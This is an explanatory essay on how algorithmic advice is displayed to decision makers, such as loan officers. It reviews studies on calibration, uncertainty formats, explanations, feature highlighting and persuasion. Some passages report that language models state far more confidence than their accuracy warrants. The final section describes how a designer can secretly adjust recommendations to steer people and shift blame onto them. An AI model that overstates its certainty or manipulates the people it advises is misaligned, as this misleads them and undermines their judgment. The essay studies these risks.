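The designer can fix this by asking for the person's opinion first and calibrating the algorithm separately for each answer, a form of multicalibration. The designer groups past cases by how confident the person was and then by bands of the algorithm's score, finds the share of positive outcomes in each group, and shows that share on the screen. In the example, the screen would show 50%, 90%, 95% and 75% for the four groups, and an officer who lends when the figure is above 80% would earn the full $125,000.

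Separate calibration makes the algorithm's confidence aligned with the person's. Perfect alignment means that the chance of a positive outcome never falls as either kind of confidence rises. If it can fall by at most α, then some rule that trusts higher confidence more comes close to the best policy. With u for the payoff of each action and outcome, its average loss is at most

$$\alpha\left[u(\text{lend, repay})-u(\text{refuse, repay})+\tfrac{3}{2}\big(u(\text{refuse, default})-u(\text{lend, default})\big)\right]$$

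For the bank, this limit is 7,000 dollars times α, or 140 dollars per application if α is 2 percentage points. The limit is loose. In the example, α is 20 points, so the limit is 1,400 dollars per application, but the actual loss is 62.50 dollars.

This method needs enough past cases in every group, and combining four levels of human confidence with five score bands already makes 20 groups. The officer must also use the new figure without adjusting it, because it already reflects the officer's opinion. An officer who sees 90% and raises it because they liked the applicant is counting that impression twice.

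Alignment might also make the algorithm easier to learn to use. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that under perfect alignment the best policy has one cut-off score for each level of the person's own confidence. With four confidence levels and 100 possible scores, a person has to learn four cut-offs instead of the best action for each of 400 combinations. The proofs concern a learning algorithm that receives the outcome of every case, even those it turns down, so these results may not carry over to lending.

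### Testing alignment with a card game

The 2023 paper's evidence from people comes from 15,063 predictions that 471 participants had made in an earlier study, across four tasks that included dating paintings and recognising cities in photographs. Participants trusted the AI more when its confidence was higher, whatever they had first thought. With the AI's help, they did better than the AI alone only on the cities task, where alignment was best. But the tasks differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that better alignment caused the better performance.

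Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, followed this with an experiment on 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black ones, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile, then saw a calibrated AI's estimate and could change their guess. The researchers controlled alignment by choosing which cards people saw. For one group, they skewed the visible cards towards the AI's estimate, which produced poor alignment. When people's first guess was wrong, those in the two better-aligned groups corrected it at least 15 percentage points more often.

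Much of that difference may come from the cards. People whose cards already matched the AI's estimate had little reason to change their minds when they saw it. The theorem about suboptimal rules can't explain the gap, because people following the best rule in which trust rises with confidence would have done almost equally well in every group.

A cleaner comparison comes from a fourth group, who saw cards skewed in the same way as the poorly aligned group's. The researchers recalibrated this group's AI within four levels of human confidence, using data from 302 of the participants. This raised the share of best guesses by only about 2 percentage points, and the evidence for a gain was strong only when people's first guess had been right. Recalibration removed less than half of the worst misalignment, so a more thorough version might help more. Before recalibrating, a bank could check its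 records for reversals like the one in the table, since without them there is little to correct.

### Percentages, frequencies and dot plots

Even a well-aligned figure is useful only if people can understand it. Much of the early research on formats for showing uncertainty used weather forecasts and bus times, which are uncertain predictions that ordinary people face every day.

In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), 304 students managed a road-maintenance company for 120 simulated winter days. Salting the roads cost 1,000 dollars and failing to salt before a freeze cost 6,000, so they should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was above one in six. At a 20% chance, for example, not salting cost 1,200 dollars on average, so salting was the better choice even if the forecast low was 35°F. Everyone saw the expected overnight low. One group saw only that,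 a second also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, a third saw it as a frequency, such as "20 out of 100 days like this", and a fourth saw advice on whether to salt. Across the dissertation's experiments, people generally decided better when forecasts included uncertainty, though the most effective format depended on the situation.

A single percentage works for salting because there is one cut-off to compare it with. A bus passenger chooses among many possible arrival times at the stop, each with its own risk of missing the bus. *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) tested ten displays for this choice on 408 people. Participants made up to 40 decisions, saw the outcome of each, and earned more for better decisions.

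The best display was a quantile dot plot, which draws the bus's arrival forecast as dots along a timeline. With 50 dots, each stands for a 2% chance. If five of them lie before the ten-minute mark, someone who reaches the stop in ten minutes has a 10% chance of missing the bus. By the end of the experiment, people using this plot made decisions worth 97% of the best possible payoff on average, about 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a predicted time. Their decisions were also more consistent. A curve showing the chance of still catching the bus at each moment did nearly as well.

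Sentences were less dependable than the plots. Each gave the chance that the bus would come at a certain time or later, and the researchers tested chances of 60%, 85% and 99%. The 60% and 99% versions worked almost as well as the plots, but the 85% version was little better than showing no uncertainty. This is odd, because 85% lies between the other two, and a designer who wants to state only one probability should test several. Interval bars, a very common format, still led to some very poor decisions.

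The dots seem to have helped people use information they already had. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) points out that every forecast in the experiment had a different average arrival time, so a perfect reasoner who knew the set of forecasts could have worked out all the probabilities from the average alone. Practice also improved decisions with the best displays by about 5 points during the experiment. New users may need an explanation of dot plots first. In pilot tests for *From Delays to Densities* (2024), people found dot plots unfamiliar and vaguer than smooth curves, but after an explanation they ranked the dots as more concrete.

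Studies of showing people the uncertainty of AI predictions have had mixed results. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) reports that people made better decisions when they saw how uncertain the AI was, on three datasets including credit applications. In a small test of nurse-scheduling software, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that showing the uncertainty of forecasts made people less confident in their decisions, and that adding the forecasts' past performance did not significantly restore their confidence. But confidence was unrelated to how well people did the task, so the drop in confidence was not a good reason to remove the uncertainty.

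Designers sometimes add a note on how much evidence supports an estimate. Two loan applicants may both have a 70% chance of repaying, one judged from thousands of similar borrowers and the other from a dozen. If both figures are calibrated, an officer who must decide now should treat the applicants alike. The difference in evidence matters only if the officer can look for more information first. People may still let the note influence them. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) cites earlier research in which showing a probability together with a verbal statement of confidence made decisions more cautious.

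### Words, and language models that rate themselves

Words such as "likely" are easy to read but don't give an exact probability. One officer may take "likely" to mean 70% and refuse the loan, while another takes it to mean 85% and grants it. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), people agree on the meaning of five expressions, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", closely enough for doctors and intelligence analysts to use them as a standard scale. Negative wording makes people less precise when they interpret it as a number. Five expressions are still too few for a bank whose cut-off falls within the range that one of them covers, unless the bank prints the range for each expression.

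Language models, the systems behind chatbots, raise a further problem because the confidence they state can have little to do with their accuracy. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested models on hard questions with ten possible answers. They got 16% to 29% right, but their stated confidence was 60 to 78 points higher than their accuracy. It was also far above the confidence implied by the probabilities the models computed for each possible answer. These models were weak on this test, so the figures don't show how the best models would do. But the title of *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes a more general reason not to treat a model's stated confidence as the chance that it is right.

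Training can help models express their actual uncertainty. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trained models to do this in words or numbers, and the numbers were slightly more faithful. A designer can also replace a model's stated confidence with its past accuracy at that confidence level. If answers that a model rates "95% sure" have been right 70% of the time, the screen should show 70%.

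Hedged language can also make people trust all of an AI's answers less. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedging lowered people's acceptance of the answers without making their decisions more accurate. A hedge on every answer can't help people tell good answers from bad. Marking the doubtful parts of an answer is more specific, but *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) warns that such fine detail may overwhelm readers.

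### A cautious AI that taught people caution

Everything so far assumes that the display should help with the decision at hand. A bank may also want its trainees to get better at judging their own certainty, and a different display may be best for that.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) asked 300 novices to estimate the chance that pictures of white blood cells showed a type associated with cancer. Participants first judged 100 cells, learning the right answer after each one. They then judged 100 more, seeing an AI's prediction after each, and finally judged 180 with neither answers nor AI. The AI was about 94% accurate, and all participants knew this. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw calibrated probabilities, which were below 10% or above 90% for more than four cells in five. A third saw only the predicted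 type.

Only the group with the cautious AI became better calibrated. The typical gap between their stated probabilities and the actual frequencies fell from roughly 25 percentage points to 20, while the other groups barely changed. At the start, participants were right about 70% of the time, but almost half of the probabilities they gave were 10% or less, or 90% or more. The calibrated AI was accurate enough to justify being nearly certain, so its confidence was a poor example for the less accurate participants.

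The cautious AI mainly lowered participants' general level of certainty. It did not teach them which cells were hard, since accuracy rose by 3 or 4 points in every group, with no clear difference between groups. The researchers connect the lower certainty to *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), where working with an AI moved people's confidence in themselves towards the AI's average. The blood-cell study ended with a test in the same session, so nobody knows whether the improvement lasts.

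The designer therefore has to choose between helping people decide now and teaching them to judge alone later. If an algorithm correctly gives an applicant a 90% chance of repaying but the screen shows a cautious 75%, the officer will refuse a profitable loan. The bank could use the cautious version for practice cases and the calibrated one for real applications. The researchers say the calibrated figure should stay available and designers should disclose any altered one. A later section covers confidence values that designers deliberately distort to change decisions.

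### Disclosing overall accuracy

People who don't know a system's record have to guess how good it is. Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026), in *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information*, compared advice from human experts, algorithms, and systems that combine the two. Participants expected the combined systems to be the most accurate but did not use their advice more. Telling participants how accurate the advice was increased their use of advice from every source, and they used the more accurate sources more.

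Disclosure may matter most when a person has to choose among systems of uneven quality. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had 330 people make 30 decisions each about skin cancer, loans and hotel reviews. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some participants were told nothing about the systems, and others saw each one's score on an accuracy test. A third of the bad systems had learned from poor data but scored as well as the good ones, so the scores were only partly informative. Another group also saw the quality of each system's training data, which revealed every bad system.

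| Bad systems among the ten | Bad system chosen, no information | Bad system chosen, accuracy shown | Bad system chosen, accuracy and data quality shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.1% | 5.5% | Not tested |
| 6 | 56.6% | 34.6% | Not tested |
| 9 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 7.7% |

The percentages cover only the decisions that people handed over. Showing the accuracy score did not change how often they did so, but it helped them choose better systems. They got about 1.2 more decisions right out of every ten when three systems were bad, and 0.8 more when six were. There was no clear gain with nine bad systems. Erlei and colleagues suggest that the task may have become too demanding, but the score was also much less useful because three bad systems and only one good one had high scores. Picking at random among those four would still mean choosing a bad one 75% of the time.

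Full information did not stop people from ignoring good advice. Participants who could identify a system that was right 90% of the time delegated only 57.7% of decisions to it, and earned about a fifth less than if they had always delegated. The researchers suggest that overconfidence and a wish to stay in control may explain this. This group had only 30 people, but the result resembles the loan specialists' reluctance to follow a more accurate AI.

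*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* describes research by Rechkemmer and Yin in which an AI's stated confidence influenced whether people believed it was right, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted its answers. Relying on observed accuracy is reasonable after many cases, but a loan officer who happens to see two bad loans in the first week may dismiss an algorithm that is right 90% of the time. The bank can reduce this risk by letting new officers practise on a representative set of past applications.

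### Misread ranges and skipped checks

People can also misunderstand an uncertainty display without noticing. Fernandes and colleagues describe how people mistake a range of uncertainty for something else. For example, if a forecast gives tomorrow's high as between 60 and 70 degrees, some readers think 60 is the expected low.

Similarly, a loan officer could easily mistake an interval around an average for the range of what individual borrowers will repay. Suppose a repayment plan has recovered 9,000 dollars on average from 400 borrowers, with a standard deviation of 2,000 between borrowers. The uncertainty about the average is 2,000 divided by the square root of 400, or 100 dollars, so a 95% interval runs from about 8,800 to 9,200. If the amounts follow a normal distribution, the range that covers 95% of borrowers is about 5,000 to 13,000. An officer deciding about one borrower needs this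 wider range, while a manager comparing two plans for the whole bank needs the interval around the average. A label such as "95 out of 100 borrowers repay between 5,000 and 13,000 dollars" makes clear which range is shown.

Even a figure that people understand may not change what they do. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people wrongly reject an AI's confident judgements when these accuse someone. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues, discussed in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration*, found that showing an AI's confidence did not improve decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. Low confidence is a useful warning only if the person can then do something the algorithm can't, such as phoning the applicant's employer.

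High confidence can lead people to check less, as the fact-checkers described earlier did when the AI was certain. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were also more confident in their own decisions when the AI was more certain, but by only 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Checking less can be sensible when the displayed confidence is calibrated. It is dangerous when the display overstates the algorithm's certainty, as a language model's uncorrected rating of its own confidence may, because people then skip checks that would have caught mistakes.

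## Showing reasons, evidence and selected facts

A confidence score can show a loan officer that a recommendation may be wrong, but not where the mistake is. To help the officer find it, the designer can show the algorithm's reasons, the evidence behind them, or a few important facts from the file. If the screen shows "refuse: no permanent job" and the officer has a letter offering the applicant a permanent job, the officer can see what the algorithm missed.

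### When a reason is informative

A reason helps people tell right advice from wrong advice only if wrong advice tends to come with worse reasons. Suppose an algorithm advises an officer and is right in 80% of cases, so the odds that a recommendation is right are 4 to 1. The officer finds the reason convincing for 90% of the right recommendations and 30% of the wrong ones. A convincing reason has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the odds to 12 to 1, a 92% chance that the advice is right. An unconvincing reason has a likelihood ratio of 10% to 70%, or 1/7, and lowers that chance to 36%. In that case, the officer should override the advice if following wrong advice is as bad as overriding right advice.

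Now suppose a more fluent algorithm gives convincing reasons 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. The ratio of the two rates is 1, so being convinced tells the officer nothing about whether the advice is right. If the reasons make the officer trust the advice more, the officer will follow more of both the right and the wrong advice.

Even this can raise accuracy if the algorithm is much better than the person, which may be why early studies of explanations looked encouraging. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed experiments in which people did better with an AI that explained itself than they did alone. In nearly all of them, the AI alone would have done better than the person and the AI together.

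### Explanations that persuade

For a fairer test, Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered the law-school admission questions mentioned earlier. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the law-school questions.

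On beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone and the AI was 84% accurate. People who saw its recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the words behind its answer reached 88%. No explanation did significantly better than confidence alone on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help.

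Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people the reasons for the AI's second-choice answer whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in these cases, but they still had to find the right answer, and their final decisions were not significantly better.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. As in earlier work, written explanations made people follow the AI's advice more, whether or not it was right. Their accuracy rose because the AI was right three times out of four.

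Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs and from the specifications separately. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not these two conclusions agreed. Participants still followed its advice more when they saw the conclusions agree, but seeing them disagree made no difference. The mistake is understandable, because outside the experiment two sources that agree are often more likely to be right. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate conclusions only when they conflict, and telling people what a conflict means for the AI's reliability. A bank, for example, could print the algorithm's past accuracy in cases of conflict.

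### Evidence without a verdict

People can check a reason more easily if they can see the evidence for it. This matters most to overseers, people whose job is to check an AI's output. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied people who checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. A second AI helped them by searching the web, picking out quotations, reasoning about each claim and giving a verdict with a confidence level.

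Across all 1,918 sentences, this AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for the average human rater. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only about 60% of the time, and people did better. The researchers therefore let the AI decide the cases where its confidence was above 62% and tested ten displays on the rest, one of which gave no help. About 72 people used each display.

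| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Search results with quotations were the only display that significantly improved accuracy overall. Raters who saw everything gained the most accuracy when the AI was right and lost the most when it was wrong. A verdict alone did not significantly mislead raters, but a verdict shown with reasoning or confidence did. Showing two AI arguments for opposite verdicts neither helped nor harmed accuracy.

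Quotations may have an advantage because they can be sound even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them, so a rater who reads the source can still reach the right answer. The result also depends on which cases people saw. The raters saw sentences on which the AI was unsure and less accurate than they were, so persuading them to follow it could do little to improve their accuracy. On cases where the AI is nearly always right, the full display might do better.

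When the AI decided the cases it was confident about and several raters voted on the rest, accuracy was 89.3% if the raters had no help and 91.3% if they had the evidence. However, the raters with evidence worked in a later round that people from earlier rounds could join, so practice may explain part of the gain. By a third round, practice had raised unassisted raters' accuracy on all the sentences from 75.1% to 82.7%. In that round, evidence no longer helped raters, and the full display with confidence made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues conclude that designers have to keep retesting displays as people improve.

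Two later studies gave raters several candidate answers with reasons. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) did this on questions where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was least confident. Seeing the model's two most likely answers, each with an explanation, raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI's suggestions were right. Where they were wrong, it rose by only 5.3 points, which could be chance.

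*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including questions about whether an AI had behaved deceptively or planned something unsafe. Some raters saw three candidate answers with reasons, in random order and without the AI's confidence. The majority answer of three raters was right 62.5% of the time without this help and 61.7% with it. But on the items that the AI got wrong when working alone, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Raters often missed the right answer even when it was among the candidates. On one set of questions about whether an AI was lying, when the AI's top answer was wrong and another candidate was right, raters chose the right one only 11% of the time.

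Having the AI split each question into smaller ones and fill in most of the answers produced a similar fall. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but raters corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes, and correcting them is the reason for having raters. Shi and colleagues did not assign raters to the conditions at random, so differences between the groups could account for some of these changes.

The way a screen presents evidence also affects whether people use it. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes two online experiments in which people rated the accuracy of a chatbot's statements about a dataset. When citations opened the steps and results behind a statement, people rated correct statements as more accurate than they did with no explanation. They also rated wrong statements as less accurate than they did with no explanation or with the chatbot's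 computer code. The code contains the same steps, but few people can read it quickly. These ratings don't show how people would have acted on the statements.

Asking people whether they like an explanation is a poor substitute for such tests. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants who checked claims rated an AI's explanations as more helpful than no explanation, and some said they had caught errors in the AI's logic by reading them. But people would probably also rate an explanation highly if it had persuaded them of something false.

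### Showing which information the algorithm uses

A designer can also list the features the algorithm uses instead of explaining each recommendation. This addresses a habit that *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2025) calls naive advice weighting. People average their own forecast with the algorithm's and give the algorithm the same weight every time, even though their private information matters only in some cases.

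For example, an officer is forecasting how much two struggling borrowers will repay. The algorithm reads the files correctly, while the officer's forecast for each borrower is 2,000 dollars too low. But the officer also knows that borrower B is about to start a better job, which adds 3,000 dollars to what B will repay.

| | Borrower A | Borrower B |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's forecast | $9,000 | $9,000 |
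| Officer's reading of the file | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Effect of private information | None | +$3,000 |
| Officer's own forecast | $7,000 | $10,000 |
| Average of the two forecasts | $8,000 | $9,500 |
| Algorithm's forecast plus private information | $9,000 | $12,000 |

The average gives the algorithm too little influence for borrower A and too much for borrower B. The officer should copy the algorithm for A and would do better to ignore it for B, so no single weight suits both. Even ignoring it gives only 10,000 dollars for B, because the officer's own forecast includes the misreading of the file. The best method is to start from the algorithm's figure and adjust it only for information the algorithm lacks, which requires knowing whether that figure already accounts for the new job.

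Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this by asking online participants to predict demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's predictions. Naive advice weighting increased their errors by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, showing people which features the algorithm used reduced error by 25%, even though they could not see how it used them. In a third, the researchers encouraged people to depart from the algorithm only because of private information, instead of averaging its predictions with their own. This reduced error by 34%.

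A list of features therefore seems to help because it shows people where their own knowledge adds something, which reasons often don't. But a list may not be enough by itself. The radiologists described earlier knew that their algorithm used only the X-ray, and they still seem to have counted the image twice. A list can also mislead if a feature on it carries some of the same information as one that isn't. An algorithm that isn't given an applicant's job letter may still detect the new salary arriving in their account, and an officer who gives the letter full weight would then count part of it twice.

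### Highlighting a few facts in each case

A loan file may contain hundreds of facts, and the officer has time to read only some. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies an algorithm that reads the whole file and shows a person a few facts chosen for that case, with no recommendation. The person can check each fact and combine it with private information.

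The best choice of facts depends on how the person interprets the selection. A naive reader takes the facts shown at face value and assumes average values for the rest. A sophisticated reader knows the selection rule and also draws conclusions from which facts the algorithm shows.

Suppose an applicant may own a small asset worth 1,000 dollars and a large one worth 9,000. All four combinations are equally likely, and the screen has room for one fact. If the applicant owns exactly one of the two assets, the designer shows whether they have the small one. Otherwise, the designer shows whether they have the large one. A sophisticated reader can always work out both facts from the one shown. For example, a reader who sees "no small asset" can work out that the applicant must own the large one.

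A naive reader who sees the same message guesses 4,500 dollars for the large asset, the average of 0 and 9,000. With values in thousands of dollars, this reader's mean squared error is 10.25. It would be 0.25 if the screen always showed the large asset. Guo and Spiess call the difference of 10 the price of complexity, the harm done by giving naive readers a display designed for sophisticated ones.

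Designing for a naive reader when the reader is sophisticated also causes unnecessary error. If both assets are worth 9,000 dollars, a naive reader does equally well whichever one the screen shows, so the designer might always show the first. The error is then 20.25 for both kinds of reader. A sophisticated reader would have no error if the designer showed the first asset when the applicant owns both or neither, and the second otherwise. Guo and Spiess call this loss the "price of simplicity". This loss and the loss from the opposite mistake both grow without limit as the assets become more valuable.

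Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive readers. A sophisticated reader, who understands the rule for choosing which facts to show, will do at least as well as a naive one with the same display. The best rule is also much easier to find for naive readers, because a computer can try every small set of facts in each case. For sophisticated readers, finding the best rule is computationally intractable in general, even if the screen shows only one fact.

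When the facts are independent yes-or-no questions, the best display for naive readers shows the most surprising answers. Suppose 3% of applicants have been bankrupt and half own their home. A naive reader who isn't told whether an applicant has been bankrupt assumes a 3% chance. Showing a bankruptcy therefore removes a squared error of 0.97², or 0.94, while showing whether the applicant owns a home removes only 0.25. For applicants who have never been bankrupt, showing that fact removes less than 0.001. A display that had to show the same single fact for every applicant would show home ownership, which is harder to guess on average, and would miss every bankruptcy.

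When facts are related, showing one can mislead a naive reader about another. Suppose each applicant is equally likely to have a tax debt, an unpaid fine or neither, but never both. If the screen shows only that an applicant has no tax debt, a naive reader raises their estimate of the chance of an unpaid fine from one-third to one-half. If the applicant has neither, showing this fact increases the reader's total squared error from 0.22 to 0.25.

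### Ten facts against forty-three

Guo and Spiess used data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul to simulate a naive reader. The reader estimated each home's value and other characteristics from the facts shown, which never included the value. An error of 1 means the estimates were no better than with no facts.

| Facts shown | Same facts for every home | Facts chosen for each home |
|---|---|---|
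| 1 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| All 43 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Showing ten facts chosen for each home cut the error by more than half compared with showing a good fixed list of ten, and also worked better than showing all 43 facts. When the algorithm could stop as soon as another fact would make the estimate worse, it typically showed 25 facts and reduced the error to 0.13.

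These figures probably overstate what a bank could achieve. The algorithm had access to the home's reported value, which it could not show, and chose facts that brought the reader's estimate closer to it. It could therefore leave out true facts that would have moved the estimate further away. A lender's algorithm would have only a forecast of who will repay, so it could only choose facts that lead the officer towards that forecast. Ten facts might then no longer be more useful than the whole file to a reader who could absorb it all. Real officers can't absorb everything, which is a separate argument for short displays, but the simulation didn't test it because its reader never got tired or distracted.

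The exercise also shows that a reader can easily infer too much from a selection of facts. A simulated sophisticated reader, who relied on an approximate model of the housing data, did slightly worse on the real homes than the naive one. With one chosen fact, the sophisticated reader's error was 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the naive reader. A designer whose aims differ from the reader's can also choose facts to steer the reader, which the next section discusses.

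### What a fact adds to what the person already uses

A fact can predict repayment well and still be useless to an officer who already takes it into account. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure what a new piece of information V adds to a person's existing decisions D:

$$\text{added value of }V=R(D\cup V)-R(D)$$

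R is the highest average payoff anyone could get from the information in brackets. The method assumes that any information people already use will show up in their decisions, so the analyst doesn't have to ask them how they decide.

Suppose the bank has 100 loan applicants and, as usual, gains 1,000 dollars on each loan that is repaid and loses 4,000 dollars on each default. The officer favours the 60 applicants with a steady income, of whom 90% repay, and doubts the other 40, of whom 70% repay. Half of each group have savings. Savings make no difference to repayment among the favoured applicants, but among the other 40, 90% of those with savings repay and only 50% of those without.

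| Information used | Best policy | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Lend to all 100 | $10,000 |
| Income | Lend to the 60 with a steady income | $30,000 |
| Savings | Lend to the 50 with savings | $25,000 |
| Officer's opinion | Lend to the 60 favoured | $30,000 |
| Officer's opinion and income | Lend to the 60 favoured | $30,000 |
| Officer's opinion and savings | Lend to the 60 favoured and 20 doubtful with savings | $40,000 |

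Income alone predicts better than savings alone, but it adds nothing to the officer's opinion, while savings add 10,000 dollars. A designer who can show only one fact should therefore show savings. Showing them could add at most 10,000 dollars, because the officer may ignore them or use them badly.

Guo and colleagues applied the measure to an experiment in which people tried to spot faked videos. People's own judgements contained about 15% of the value in all the available information, and the AI's predictions contained about 65%. People who had seen the AI's predictions reached only about 30%, so they left most of the AI's information unused. By the same measure, knowing whether a face flickered would have added more to people's judgements than to the AI's predictions.

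The researchers then built an explanation on this idea. SHAP, a widely used method, divides an algorithm's prediction among its features by adding them in every possible order and averaging how much each one changes the prediction. The new method, ILIV-SHAP, instead divides the value that the prediction adds to people's own decisions. A large garage might raise a predicted house price a great deal, yet get a low ILIV-SHAP score because people already allow for it.

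Guo and colleagues had 421 people estimate the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Participants saw six features of each house, but the researchers had disguised two of them as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" with altered numbers. One AI used all six features, and the other used only the four that people could understand. Both were off by a little over 14% on average, but the six-feature AI could add more information to people's own estimates.

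| Explanation shown with the six-feature AI | Fall in people's average error |
|---|---|
| None | 5.96 points |
| SHAP | 5.88 points |
| SHAP, with features highlighted by ILIV-SHAP | 6.94 points |

Highlighting the features that added something helped, while showing ordinary SHAP values did not. With the four-feature AI, the same highlighting produced a fall of only 5.31 points, smaller than the average fall of 5.96 points for that AI across all three displays. Highlighting therefore seems to help only when the AI has enough to add.

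The researchers created the gap in people's knowledge by disguising two features, so the size of the gain may not carry over to experts. It is also unclear from the average error whether the highlights helped people judge when to trust the AI or just moved them closer to its predictions. To use the method, a bank would first need a record of decisions its officers made without the algorithm, along with the outcomes.

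## When the designer and the decision maker want different things

The displays described so far can serve the designer's interests as easily as the decision maker's. Suppose the vendor of the bank's lending software earns a fee on every loan, while the bank gains only if the borrower repays. A vendor that knows how to make a hesitant officer act on a good score can also get bad loans approved.

### The prosecutor and the judge

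The standard example comes from Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's 2011 paper *Bayesian Persuasion*. A prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. Thirty percent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when the chance of guilt is at least 50 percent. The judge reasons perfectly and knows how the prosecutor investigates, and the prosecutor must report every result truthfully.

With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. An investigation that always reveals the truth leads to 30 convictions in 100 cases. The prosecutor does best with one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. It incriminates 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones, so an incriminated defendant has a 50% chance of being guilty. That is just enough for the judge to convict all 60.

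| Investigation (100 defendants) | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Selective | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Complete | 30 | 0 | 100 |

The prosecutor gets all the benefit of the evidence, so the judge makes no more correct decisions than with no investigation. In general, the highest conviction rate the prosecutor can achieve is the share of guilty defendants divided by the judge's cut-off, which here is 0.3/0.5, or 60%.

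The software vendor can do the same. Suppose half of all applicants would repay, the vendor's algorithm can tell exactly which ones, and the officer lends when the chance of repayment is at least 80%. The software can then mark 62.5% of applicants "lend", and the officer will approve them all because 80% of them will repay. On 100 applications, the bank gains $50,000 on the good loans and loses the same amount on the bad ones. In the earlier example, pooling scores into a "yes" helped a biased officer make better decisions, but an officer can't tell from the word alone whether the pooling serves the bank or the vendor.

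Being hard to persuade can protect the decision maker. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* models people who move only part of the way from their initial belief to the belief the evidence supports. If the judge moves halfway, the prosecutor needs evidence that implies a 70% chance of guilt to raise the judge's belief in guilt from 30% to 50%. The prosecutor can then win only 43 convictions in 100 cases, 13 of them wrongful, and the judge is now right in 87.

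### How far recommendations can control a decision

The prosecutor has to follow an announced procedure, but in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, Xu and Dean (2023) study what a designer could achieve by quietly adjusting each recommendation. In their basic model, the algorithm can identify the best decision, and the person has no private information and responds to recommendations by a fixed rule. The designer has full control if, in every case, some recommendation leads to the decision the designer wants.

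One example is a loan manager who underweights high probabilities by taking the square root of the odds. A true 80% chance of repayment, or odds of 4, then counts as odds of 2, or 67%. If the screen shows 94% instead, the manager acts as if the chance were 80%. In another example, a judge is more lenient towards women. To make the judge decide on 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, for both a man and a woman who deserve it, the designer shows two false figures, 0.64 for him and 0.27 for her.

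A designer cannot use recommendations to get a decision outside the range the decision maker is willing to consider. For example, if a judge never goes above 0.6 for a certain kind of defendant, no recommendation will produce a decision of 0.8.

The designer can learn a person's decision rule from truthful recommendations alone if the cases vary enough and include two that look the same to the person but have different recommendations. Xu and Dean warn that a secretly manipulative system would allow "accountability laundering", in which the judge takes the blame for decisions that the designer controls.

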